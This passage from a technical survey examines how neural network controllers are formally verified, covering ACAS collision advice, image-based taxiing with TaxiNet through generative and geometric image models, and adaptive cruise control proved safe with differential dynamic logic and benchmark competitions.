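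Both methods would also reproduce any encounter in which the table's own advice leads to a collision. Neither paper tests whether the aircraft stay apart.

### What regulators would need

The internationally accepted measure is the risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. Regulators do not ask for proof that an NMAC is impossible. Suppose that 100 NMACs would occur without a system, and that the system prevents 95 of them but causes 3 new ones. The risk ratio is 0.08, which looks excellent but does not reveal that the system caused three of the eight NMACs that still occur. A backward search can find individual cases that the system causes, but it does not show how often they would happen.

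Developers estimate the risk ratio by simulating encounters drawn from statistical models of real traffic. The models behind ACAS X are based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) assigns probabilities to the intruder's movements and bounds the resulting risk, which brings verification closer to this approach. The bound still depends on how well those probabilities describe what real pilots do.

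Safety is only part of the assessment. Needless alerts and frequent reversals make pilots distrust a system, so the retrained HorizontalCAS, which gained its safety margin by alerting more often, would not necessarily be an improvement. Flight tests also reveal problems that simulation misses. The developers of ACAS Xa, the version for large passenger aircraft, flew 279 scripted encounters, tested it in ordinary operations for nine months, and then adjusted its alerts and its tracking of other aircraft. A new system also needs an agreed international standard, approval for each type of aircraft, procedures for pilots and controllers, and monitoring in service.

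*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* points out that aviation software standards expect developers to show that each component does exactly what its specification requires, but a neural network usually lacks a complete specification. A lookup table can serve as one, and Christensen and colleagues argue that a network that agrees with the table at every grid point meets several objectives in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning. Katz, Moss and colleagues expect neural networks to need new approval processes that consider the wider system around them. For collision advice, that system includes imperfect sensors, pilots who respond slowly and intruders that turn, all of which Bak and Tran's model leaves out.

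## Steering a taxiing aircraft from camera images

The collision-advice networks take distances, angles and speeds as inputs, so a set of encounters is a set of inputs, but for a network that takes camera images, nobody can write down which images correspond to a given aircraft position. The usual test case is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft close to the centre line.

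A forward-facing camera on the right wing takes a picture, and a neural network uses it to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line (the cross-track error) and the angle between its heading and the line (the heading error). A conventional controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle. The cycle repeats as the aircraft moves. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020).

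*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a network with 24 layers, five of them convolutional. Researchers who attempt proofs about the image inputs usually study a much smaller version, TinyTaxiNet, which takes grayscale images of 8 by 16 pixels.

### Positions and pixels

The requirement concerns positions, but TinyTaxiNet's input is 128 pixel values. In the usual form of the requirement, X would have to contain every picture the camera could take from a given position. Those pictures depend on the paint, the light, the weather and how far along the runway the aircraft is, and no formula describes them all. Yang and Rinard could verify position estimates because they used an idealised road, for which the camera's position fully determines the picture.

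Verifying local robustness avoids the problem but doesn't solve it, because it covers only small changes to the pixels of a known image, and a shadow changes some pixels by a large amount.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with an image generator, a network that produces a picture for a given state of the aircraft. They took 10,000 training pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with the aircraft up to 11 metres either side of the centre line and turned up to 30 degrees either way. All the pictures came from one 200-metre stretch of runway.

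They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces pictures and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Each network improves by training against the other. Besides the cross-track error p and the heading error θ, the generator receives two extra numbers, z1 and z2, which have no fixed meaning but let it produce different pictures for the same p and θ. For example, one picture may show a painted dash of the centre line, and another the gap between two dashes.

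This generator used convolutions that most verifiers of the time could not handle, so Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a simpler ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units each, to imitate its pictures. They also trained such a network directly against the discriminator, but it produced only pictures taken between dashes. This is a common GAN failure called mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of pictures that pass as real.

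The generator's output then became the input of TinyTaxiNet. The combined network takes four numbers (p, θ, z1 and z2) and returns estimates of p and θ. Ranges for the four inputs define a set of images, so the set no longer has to be specified separately for the verifier.

### From steering limits to a proof

At each time step Δt, the aircraft's state changes as follows:

p becomes p + v·Δt·sin θ

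θ becomes θ + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ

Here v is the taxiing speed of 5 metres per second, L is the distance of 5 metres between the front and back wheels, and φ is the steering angle. With angles in degrees, the controller sets

φ = −0.74·p̂ − 0.44·θ̂,

where p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates. The controller updates φ once a second and holds it in between. Suppose the aircraft is 5 metres off the line and parallel to it. If both estimates are exact, φ is −3.7 degrees. A second later the aircraft has turned about 3.7 degrees towards the line but is only about 0.16 metres closer to it.

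Katz, Corso and colleagues required that the aircraft never leave the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centre line, and that the controller guide it towards the centre.

They divided the ranges of p and θ into 128 parts each, giving 16,384 cells of about 0.17 metres by 0.47 degrees. For each cell, they used branch and bound over the four inputs to find the smallest and largest steering angles the joined network could produce for any state in the cell and any allowed z1 and z2.

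The steering limits determine where the aircraft can go next. Sine and tangent both increase over the angles involved, so the extreme values of each state variable occur at the extreme angles. For a cell with p between 4.98 and 5.16 metres and θ between 0 and 0.47 degrees, and a steering angle between −4.5 and −3 degrees, the equations put p between 4.98 and 5.20 metres and θ between about −4.5 and −2.5 degrees after a one-second step. This box overlaps ten cells, and the method treats all ten as possible successors.

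To prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, the program marks every cell more than 10 metres from the centre line. It then marks any cell with a marked successor and repeats this until nothing changes. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never leave the runway. A marked cell is inconclusive, because the marking may rely on extra successors that the aircraft cannot actually reach.

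The proof covers starting positions across the whole runway, provided the heading error is reasonably small. The inconclusive cells on the runway are near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards and probably having too little time to turn back. For the requirement about the centre, the program searched forwards from every position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. The computed set of possible states shrank to a small region around the centre line and stopped changing after 16 seconds, so the aircraft stays in that region from then on.

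These requirements are looser than Boeing's. An aircraft 9 metres from the centre line is still on the runway, and "towards the centre" sets no limit in metres.

### Pictures the generator cannot produce

The theorem applies to the joined network, which generates its pictures from four numbers. These pictures are a small fraction of all possible 128-pixel pictures, and a camera picture will hardly ever match one exactly, so the proof may not cover any picture the camera takes. The proof is useful only if real pictures are close to generated ones and the network responds similarly to both.

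Katz, Corso and colleagues tested the gap between X-Plane's pictures and the generated ones in two ways. They simulated taxiing from nine starting positions, once with each kind of picture, and the paths looked similar. They also used a verifier to find the closest picture the generator can produce to each training picture. The generator they chose came closer to the training pictures than the one with mode collapse, and in its worst match the runway's edge was at a slightly wrong angle.

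This measurement, which they call recall, is good for comparing generators, but it does not extend the proof to the training pictures, because a small difference in pixels could still cause a large difference in steering. A stronger proof would allow for noise around each generated picture at least as large as the measured distance. They suggest combining the generator with noise in this way as future work.

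They also shrank the set X after the first verification runs revealed that the generator often produced flawed pictures when z1 or z2 was near the end of its range. They reduced both ranges from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36 per cent of the combinations but hardly affected the recall. The change is reasonable if real pictures never have those flaws, since impossible pictures make a proof harder but not invalid. If it removed any realistic pictures, the proof would not cover the situations they show.

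### Searching the simulator for failures

Fremont and colleagues had tested Boeing's own system in X-Plane a year earlier. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that runs simulations and searches for violations of a specification. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centre line, so they gave it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line. It then had to stay there until the end of the 30-second run.

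In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this specification 55.2 per cent of the time and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. VerifAI records how far each run stayed inside or outside the limit, so Fremont and colleagues could plot this margin against each condition. The system did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted markings.

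The system performed erratically on cloudless afternoons, even though the images were bright and clear. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the image shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They then repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run met the specification, so the network rather than the steering controller had caused the failures.

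They retrained the network on the same number of pictures, drawn from more varied conditions.

| Training pictures | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Varied conditions, spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra pictures of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network still strayed several metres at the crossing, and it did worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway. More data did not always help. The success rate of the network trained on random conditions fell from 82 to 73 per cent after further training on additional pictures of the crossing.

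None of these figures is a proof. Even 4,000 random runs without a failure would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 0.075 per cent. However, the search covered the morning light, the afternoon shadow and the crossing, which the later proof by Katz, Corso and colleagues does not. Their generator was trained on 200 metres of runway, and they left other weather and times of day to future work.

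### Steering more than once a second

Updating the steering more often normally improves control, but it makes the cell method fail. At 100 updates per second, an aircraft pointing 1 degree away from the centre line moves sideways by less than a millimetre per step and needs about two seconds to cross a cell. The method records only which cells the aircraft may be in. If an aircraft at a cell's outer edge can enter the next cell, the method therefore counts every position in that next cell as possible, including the far edge. In the analysis, the aircraft can then cross one cell every hundredth of a second. Its heading changes too little in that time to guarantee that it leaves its current range of headings, so the method cannot rule out the aircraft drifting outwards until it leaves the runway.

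ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured the effect on the same joined network. The table gives the share of starting cells for which their analysis found that the aircraft stays on the runway.

| Steering updates | Share of cells |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
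| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, with wider margins | 83% |

For continuous steering, they replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula and a margin of error:

φ = a·p + b·θ + c, give or take a margin.

If the network's estimates were exact, a would be −0.74 and b would be −0.44. Given the formula, an existing tool for differential equations can compute where the aircraft may go. The aircraft can leave its cell during a time step, so the formula must hold over a region larger than the cell. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues estimated that region from simulations, checked that the computed motion stayed inside it, and enlarged it when it didn't.

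The method is sound only if the network's steering always stays within the margin. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to prove this with two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, but got no result for about 80 per cent of the cells, even though they allowed α,β-CROWN up to 12 hours. The verifiers proved the margin for most of the remaining cells, but found a few counterexamples that exceeded it by about 5 per cent. The researchers then widened all the margins by 10 per cent, which gives the last row of the table. The 83 per cent figure therefore depends on margins that are unproven for most cells. The rows for fixed update rates also depend on margins of this kind.

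These questions became LinearizeNN, a benchmark in the verification competition. The property compares the network's output with a formula in its inputs, so the benchmark attaches extra layers to do the comparison, as Ladner and colleagues describe. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues suspect that verifiers handle such properties poorly because developers built these tools for conditions on the output alone. Another likely reason is that the margins equal the largest differences the researchers had found. The true extremes therefore lie almost exactly at those margins, and a verifier with even slightly loose bounds can't decide whether the property holds.

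### Modelling the errors instead of the pictures

Some researchers model only the network's errors, without generating images. An earlier study measured TaxiNet's performance on a Boeing data set, converted the results into error probabilities, and estimated how likely the whole system was to fail. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) refines this by splitting the data into bright and dark images, with separate error probabilities for each. It analyses 20 time steps in each lighting condition and combines the results to study changes between the two.

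The split matters when errors come in clusters. Suppose the network misjudges 1 per cent of bright pictures and 21 per cent of dark ones, and three misjudgements in a row put the aircraft in danger. A single model based on the average of 11 per cent gives a probability of 0.13 per cent for three in a row. Separate models give 0.93 per cent in the dark and almost zero in bright light, or 0.46 per cent overall, which is more than three times the single model's figure. If errors also clustered within the dark pictures, the separate models would understate the risk too. In any case, the result is an estimate for pictures like those in the data set and does not guarantee anything for every picture.

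*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* uses no data about the network's accuracy. It allows for the worst possible estimates and derives the assumptions about them that are needed to keep the aircraft safe. Someone must then show that the real network satisfies those assumptions, which again raises the question of which images it will receive.

### World models

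A world model is a network that learns to predict what a system's sensors will record. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, proposed using one in place of a GAN. They object that a GAN's extra inputs, such as z1 and z2, have no physical meaning. A verifier has to allow for the whole range of these inputs, which can produce many pictures that no camera would take. Their world model is deterministic, meaning it has no extra inputs and returns exactly one picture for each state.

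The image generator is trained to be most accurate in the parts of the picture that affect the controller. To find these parts, Geng and colleagues cover small patches of each picture in turn and measure how much the controller's command changes. They then give pixels in influential patches more weight in the training error. A second term penalises differences between the controller's commands for the real and generated pictures. If this term has too much weight, the model starts to fit the controller instead of the camera, and the pictures get worse while the commands hardly improve.

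The method was tested on a simulated braking car and three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but not on taxiing. Its images had a mean squared error 3.2 to 16.6 times lower than a GAN's, and the verifier's bounds on how well the system meets its specification were 1.9 to 69 times tighter than with the GAN.

Part of that gain may come from covering fewer images. At the same cross-track and heading errors, the camera may see either a dash of the runway's centre line or a gap. A deterministic model produces only one image for each pair of errors, so the proof leaves out at least one of these cases.

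Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the variation but give each extra input a stated range and a physical meaning, such as lighting. The state determines the shapes in the picture, and the extra inputs change the picture's appearance by rescaling and shifting whole layers of the network's intermediate results. A proof then covers a range of physical conditions that an engineer can understand. Rescaling whole layers seems better suited to overall brightness than to a shadow whose edge moves across the picture.

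On taxiing images kept out of training, their model had a root-mean-square error of 0.032, compared with 0.041 for Katz, Corso and colleagues' small generator. The two networks are almost the same size, with about 230,000 parameters each. A world model with only 50,000 parameters also had a lower error than the generator, at 0.037.

Akinwande and colleagues ran their verifier on a braking problem in which a car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The starting distances and speeds are divided into 10,000 cells. The problem comes from 2025 work by Cai, Fan and Bak, who had also redone the taxiing proof. Akinwande and colleagues did not repeat that proof.

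| Source of pictures | Verification by | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

More than half of the proofs for the greyscale images came from combining a forward search with a backward one. The program computes where the car can be at an intermediate step, then shows that it cannot crash from there in the time left. In the colour test, the program had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells.

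The colour result also required changing the car's own network. The original network estimates distance with attention layers, which are hard to bound, so Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional one. In a separate comparison, given about ten GPU-hours for each network, the verifier proved 120 cells for the convolutional network and 10 for an attention network of the original size. The attention network was more accurate, however, with a mean distance error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the convolutional one.

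All of these world models were trained on simulated images. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no theorem bounds how much the models' images can differ from those of a real camera.

### Deriving the pictures from runway geometry

The edges of a runway are straight lines of known size and position, so the laws of perspective determine where they appear in a picture. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, used this fact to verify a network that lands an aircraft. In an ideal pinhole camera with focal length f, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a distance of

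f·X/Z

from the middle of the picture. An edge 20 metres to the side therefore appears twice as far from the middle at 200 metres as at 400.

A ReLU network cannot compute this division exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoided it by describing the aircraft's state with the image coordinates of the two ends of a runway edge, plus one number calculated from those coordinates, instead of height, distance and pitch. Deciding whether the edge crosses a given pixel then requires only linear formulas and a comparison of signs. ReLUs can make this comparison because two non-zero numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|.

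The resulting network draws the runway edges exactly as the ideal camera would. Its weights are computed from the camera's dimensions, so it needs no training. Drawing a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels takes 17,408 ReLUs for each edge. Joining this network to the landing controller produces a single network that maps the aircraft's state to its command, which a verifier can then analyze, as in the taxiing proof but without a learned generator.

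Santa Cruz and Shoukry then divided the states into 4,096 regions. They calculated how far the controller's command could differ from its value at the centre of a region without violating the safety requirement, and used a verifier to check that the command stayed within that limit. This is a robustness property, but its tolerance comes from the task. Each region took 76 seconds on average, so all 4,096 would take about 86 hours at that rate.

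The safety requirement was modest, since the aircraft only had to avoid one dangerous combination of position and steep pitch for two seconds of flight (20 steps of 0.1 seconds). The permitted difference in the command was 1.1 radians per second, or about 63 degrees per second, which is very loose for an aircraft. The paper mentions that the aircraft must land before the end of the runway, but the experiment does not test this.

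Other scenes contain several objects that move separately. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, give each object its own picture and a mask m, which records how much of each pixel the object covers. For one object in front of a background,

pixel = (1 − m)·background + m·object.

If a robot arm's angle lies between 40 and 45 degrees, the method finds linear bounds on every pixel of the rotated arm and of its mask, then combines them with this formula. A single uncertain number, the angle, describes the whole change, as with the shared rotation of the radio symbols.

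Estornell and colleagues applied the method to a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-part arm, using colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Computing the bounds on images of that size took between 4 and 26 seconds per time step. The bounds on future states became looser over time, especially with larger images. The method needs a scene that divides neatly into known objects, so they consider it best suited to simulated environments.

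*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) uses geometry to train a network that estimates a camera's position and orientation from images of a flat object of known shape, such as a runway marking or a traffic sign. The method guarantees a limit on the network's error. In a test with real camera images of a traffic sign, the estimates were consistent with this limit.

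If the network's estimates were wrong by at most 0.5 metres and 2 degrees, the steering angle would differ from the ideal one by at most 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.25 degrees. A closed-loop verifier could treat that difference as a disturbance, so the rest of the proof would not need to consider the camera images.

The guarantee requires that the whole object be in view and that the black-and-white picture differ from the ideal one only by a limited amount of pixel noise. Positions that produce the same picture must also lie close together, because no network could tell them apart. A marking that looks the same after half a turn violates this last condition unless one of the two directions is excluded in advance. For scenes that contain other objects, Santa Cruz and colleagues add a network that first finds the marking and has its own guarantee.

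None of these geometric methods models weather, lighting or surface texture in any detail. The landing proof assumes that the camera image contains only clean lines on an empty background, with no noise. Of the failures that Fremont and colleagues found, a geometric model could include the crossing runway by adding its lines, but it would have no direct way to represent dim morning light. A noise allowance may cover scattered wrong pixels, but the aircraft's shadow can darken a connected patch large enough to use up the whole allowance. A learned generator can reproduce the shadows that will appear in the camera's images if its training images contain similar ones.

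## Cruise control: keeping a safe distance

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it when it gets too close to the car ahead. The controller receives a few measurements instead of images, and short equations describe how both cars move, so a verifier can analyse the whole loop without an image generator. Some closed-loop proofs cover a few seconds of driving from a stated set of starting positions, while others show that the cars never collide, however long the trip lasts.

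### Two cars on a straight road

The usual test case comes from ARCH-COMP, an annual contest for tools that verify physical systems and their controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the state with six numbers: the position x, speed v and acceleration a of each car. Each car obeys

dx/dt = v

dv/dt = a

da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001·v²

Here c is the acceleration the controller commands, and the last term is air drag. The car responds with a lag, so half a second after a new command, its acceleration has moved about 63 per cent of the way to the commanded value.

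The network has five layers of 20 neurons and updates the follower's command every 0.1 seconds. Its inputs are the set speed (30 metres per second), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), the follower's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. At every moment, the property requires

gap ≥ 10 + 1.4·(follower's speed).

When the follower drives at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), the gap must be at least 10 + 42 = 52 metres. A gap of 60 metres is therefore enough, but 50 metres fails even though the cars are far from touching. If the follower slows to 20 metres per second, the required gap falls to 38 metres.

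### Five seconds of driving

The lead car starts 90 to 110 metres along the road, travelling at 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The follower starts at 10 to 11 metres, travelling at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The lead car then brakes with a command of −2 metres per second squared, and for 5 seconds, or 50 calls to the network, the gap must stay large enough.

Finite-time reachability tools compute a reachable set for each call in turn. At the first call, the gap lies between 79 and 100 metres. Suppose the tool bounds the network's first command between −1 and 0.5. Because of the lag, the follower's acceleration after 0.1 seconds is only between about −0.19 and 0.08. Its speed has hardly changed, and the gap lies between about 79.2 and 100.2 metres. The tool then bounds the network's output over these new ranges and repeats the process until the 5 seconds are over.

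The tools differ mainly in how they store the sets. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre point plus several line segments, each scaled by its own number between −1 and 1. If speed and gap both depend on the same number, the set captures how they change together, which a box can't capture. A polynomial zonotope also allows products of these numbers, so it can have curved sides. NNV uses star sets, which are similar but put linear constraints on the scaling numbers. CROWN-Reach bounds the network with α-CROWN and describes the cars' motion by polynomials with an error margin.

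Akinwande and colleagues describe the trade-off between these designs. CORA uses one kind of set for both the network and the plant, which preserves the connections between them but limits how it can analyse the network. CROWN-Reach analyses the network and plant separately, so it can handle larger networks but must combine two different descriptions.

All four tools in the 2026 contest proved the cruise-control property. immrax took 0.1 seconds, JuliaReach 0.5, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. NNV did not enter this category in 2026, though it had the year before (Manzanas Lopez, 2025). immrax's proof is for a slightly different system, because it assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. This assumption can affect the result. On a pendulum benchmark in the same contest, immrax found a violation where the other three tools proved the property.

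The cruise-control property is also much easier to satisfy than it looks, because a follower that ignores the lead car and holds 30.2 metres per second satisfies it. In the worst starting position, the follower is 79 metres behind. Over the next 5 seconds it covers 151 metres while the braking lead car covers about 139, leaving a gap of 67 metres when the property requires only 52.3. The follower would break the safe-distance rule between the sixth and seventh second and hit the lead car after about ten. A five-second proof therefore rules out a network that accelerates hard towards the car ahead, but it does not show that the network ever brakes.

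A longer horizon would make the test more demanding, but the computed sets grow with every step. None of the contest's networks has more than a thousand neurons, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the returning tools settled essentially the same problems as in 2025. On the problem of balancing a pole on a cart, where the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, CORA succeeded only after each range in the starting set was shrunk to 40 per cent of its width. No fixed horizon would be enough, since the length of a trip isn't known in advance.

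### A condition that keeps the car safe for ever

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer remove the time limit. They first prove that every controller in a family is safe, without involving a neural network, and then verify that the network belongs to that family.

Their model is simpler than the contest's. Let p be the gap, w the closing speed (the follower's speed minus the lead car's) and a the follower's acceleration. The lead car never changes speed, so

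dp/dt = −w and dw/dt = a.

The follower can brake at any rate up to B, and the controller chooses a new acceleration at least every T seconds. The only safety requirement is that p stays above zero.

If the follower brakes as hard as it can, it closes another w²/(2B) metres before the two speeds match. It can therefore still avoid a crash as long as

p > 0 and p ≥ w²/(2B).

An acceleration a is acceptable if the follower could still brake in time after T more seconds:

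p − w·T − a·T²/2 > (w + a·T)²/(2B).

If moderate braking brings the closing speed to zero before the T seconds are up, the gap must also be positive at that moment, when it is smallest. Full braking is always acceptable.

Suppose B is 8 metres per second squared, roughly what a car can manage on a dry road, and T is 0.1 seconds. A follower 60 metres behind and closing at 30 metres per second needs 56.25 metres to brake. If it holds its speed for 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks to 57 metres, which is still enough. If it instead accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it violates the condition, because the gap shrinks to 56.99 metres and the braking distance grows to 57.0025 metres. After one step at constant speed, the follower can't hold its speed for another and has to brake at about 6 metres per second squared or harder.

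The safety proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix computer instructions with differential equations. It is typically used to state that a property holds after every possible run of a program. In this program, the controller picks any acceptable acceleration, the cars move for up to T seconds, and the two steps repeat any number of times. The proof is by induction. The follower starts in a state from which it can still brake in time, every acceptable acceleration leads to another such state, and p is positive in all of them. The proof covers any number of repetitions, so it has no time limit. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks it.

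A further tool, ModelPlex, turns the description of acceptable actions into a formula. The neural network verifier then has to prove that

for every p and w from which the follower can still brake in time, the network's output is an acceptable a.

This is an open-loop property, but unlike most of those written for ACAS Xu, it comes with a proof that the whole system stays safe if the network satisfies the property on every call. After the network is retrained, only the verifier has to run again.

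### Squares, products and many cases

The condition above contains squares and products and joins several clauses with "and" and "or", so it does not fit the simple linear form that most verifiers accept. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote Mosaic, a procedure that reduces the problem to linear questions for an existing verifier, nnenum.

Mosaic first replaces each curve with pieces that lie on one side of it. Suppose w is between 0 and 100. When w is at most 50, a gap p of at least 50²/(2B) guarantees that p ≥ w²/(2B). When w is larger, a gap of at least 100²/(2B) is enough. Both tests are linear in p and w because B is fixed.

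Next, Mosaic divides the inputs into non-overlapping regions and lists the forbidden outputs for each one. The verifier then analyses each region once instead of repeating the analysis for every combination of clauses. The cruise-control problem becomes 20 linear questions. For the vertical collision problem described below, multiplying out the clauses could produce up to 39 trillion questions, whereas Mosaic produces about 19,000.

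The linear pieces are only approximate, so some counterexamples are false alarms. To filter these out, Mosaic fixes every ReLU in its state at the counterexample, which leaves a linear formula. It then passes that formula and the exact condition to a solver for polynomial arithmetic. The solver handles only two unknowns, p and w, however large the network is. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, and it can list every region in which the network chooses a forbidden action.

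### Results for cruise control

Teuber and colleagues trained two networks by reinforcement learning, one with two layers of 64 ReLUs and one with four. They report violations only for the larger network, which output a forbidden acceleration on about 3 per cent of the inputs. Simulations starting in those regions ended in crashes. The researchers then trained the network further, starting about 13 per cent of the practice runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds of this training, the verifier proved the network safe except when the gap was below 0.08 and the speeds were almost equal. They propose a separate emergency brake for those cases. The analyses took between 47 and 300 seconds.

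The experiments used unrealistic numbers for a car, setting the braking deceleration B to 100 and allowing closing speeds of up to 200. If the units are metres and seconds, the car brakes at about ten times the acceleration due to gravity, and a follower closing at 30 metres per second needs only 4.5 metres to match the lead car's speed. The method would work the same way with realistic brakes, but the verified networks would not be safe in a real car.

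They also ran tools from the 2022 closed-loop contest on the larger network, using 0.009 per cent of the states. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second. CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR gave no answer in any configuration they tried. The new method covered all the states, for unlimited time, in 124 seconds.

CORA and JuliaReach solve the contest's own benchmark within seconds, so the results of the comparison depend on the problem as much as on the tools. In the contest, the cars start with at least 26 metres more than the required gap, which leaves room for loose bounds. A proof for all time must also cover states in which only hard braking is acceptable, where even the slightest overestimate of the reachable states includes a crash. Leaving those states out does not solve the problem, because with one such setting NNV "verified" the original network, which does cause crashes.

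### Results for vertical collision advice

Teuber and colleagues applied the same method to VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. An earlier proof in differential dynamic logic had established which advice is safe, so they could reuse its conditions. They checked eight networks of 270 ReLUs each, one for each kind of previous advice other than "clear of conflict". The check covered intruders in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below the pilot's aircraft, with 6 to 40 seconds left before the two aircraft lose horizontal separation.

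The two networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed. Each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe advice, and listing them took roughly four to five and a half hours per network. In one counterexample, the pilot is following advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more when the network instead advises a descent at the same rate, and a near mid-air collision occurs 6 seconds later. When the intruder was allowed to climb or descend, even the two networks that had passed gave unsafe advice.

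Julian and Kochenderfer had proved VerticalCAS safe for level intruders and pilots who respond at once. Both results can be right because Julian and Kochenderfer searched the states reached by following the system's advice from the start of an encounter, whereas Teuber and colleagues considered every state from which a collision is still avoidable. Some of those states may never arise if the pilot has followed the advice from the start, but they could if the pilot was slow to respond or the intruder has just levelled off.

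The two positive results, like the earlier proof they build on, do not cover the advice "clear of conflict". They therefore show that no instruction to climb or descend leads to a collision, but not that the system gives an instruction when one is needed.

ARCH-COMP also has a vertical benchmark, with smaller networks and a ten-second horizon. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for those ten seconds, even though they start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation. The own aircraft begins 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descends at one of four rates. At the two fastest rates, no advice can satisfy the property. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second is only 99.5 feet above it two seconds later, even if the pilot pulls up as hard as the model allows. The tools correctly report violations in these cases,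 but the violations are neither evidence against the network nor near mid-air collisions.

### The non-linear benchmark of 2026

The main verification competition now includes non-linear properties. Ladner and colleagues list a new benchmark, "adaptive cruise control non-linear", with one network, 50 instances and about 100 seconds per instance. It exists only in VNN-LIB 2.0 because the older version of the language could not express non-linear arithmetic.

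| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| PyRAT | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| n2v | 23 | 16 | 39 |
| NNV | 18 | 1 | 19 |

These are good results for a kind of property that most verifiers could not take as input a few years ago. But the competition report does not describe the benchmark, so it is unclear whether the benchmark's conditions resemble the braking condition above or imply anything about the cars' safety over time.

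α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 instances and Vibecheck found counterexamples in 17, so the tools disagreed on at least one. Neither tool lost points, probably because of a rule for borderline cases. The organisers accept a counterexample if the network's output violates the property to within 0.0001, but they do not treat it as evidence against another tool's proof. A violation that small hardly matters for a car, and a requirement with a small safety margin would avoid the problem.

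### What the lead car may do

Both cruise-control proofs assume that the lead car does not brake hard. In the contest, it brakes at about 2 metres per second squared, a quarter of what an emergency stop can reach, and in the model of Teuber and colleagues it does not brake at all.

The second assumption makes the guarantee much weaker than "safe for ever" suggests. When both cars travel at the same speed, w is zero and any positive gap is acceptable. A network could follow one metre behind a lorry at 30 metres per second and satisfy the condition on every call, but the theorem would no longer apply if the lorry braked.

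The contest's rule would forbid such tailgating, but it doesn't depend on the lead car's speed and so allows some unsafe gaps. Neither requirement therefore implies the other. Suppose the follower travels at 30 metres per second and a stationary car is 55 metres ahead. The rule requires only 52 metres, so the follower satisfies it. Braking at its maximum of 8 metres per second squared, the follower needs 56.25 metres to stop, so a crash is unavoidable.

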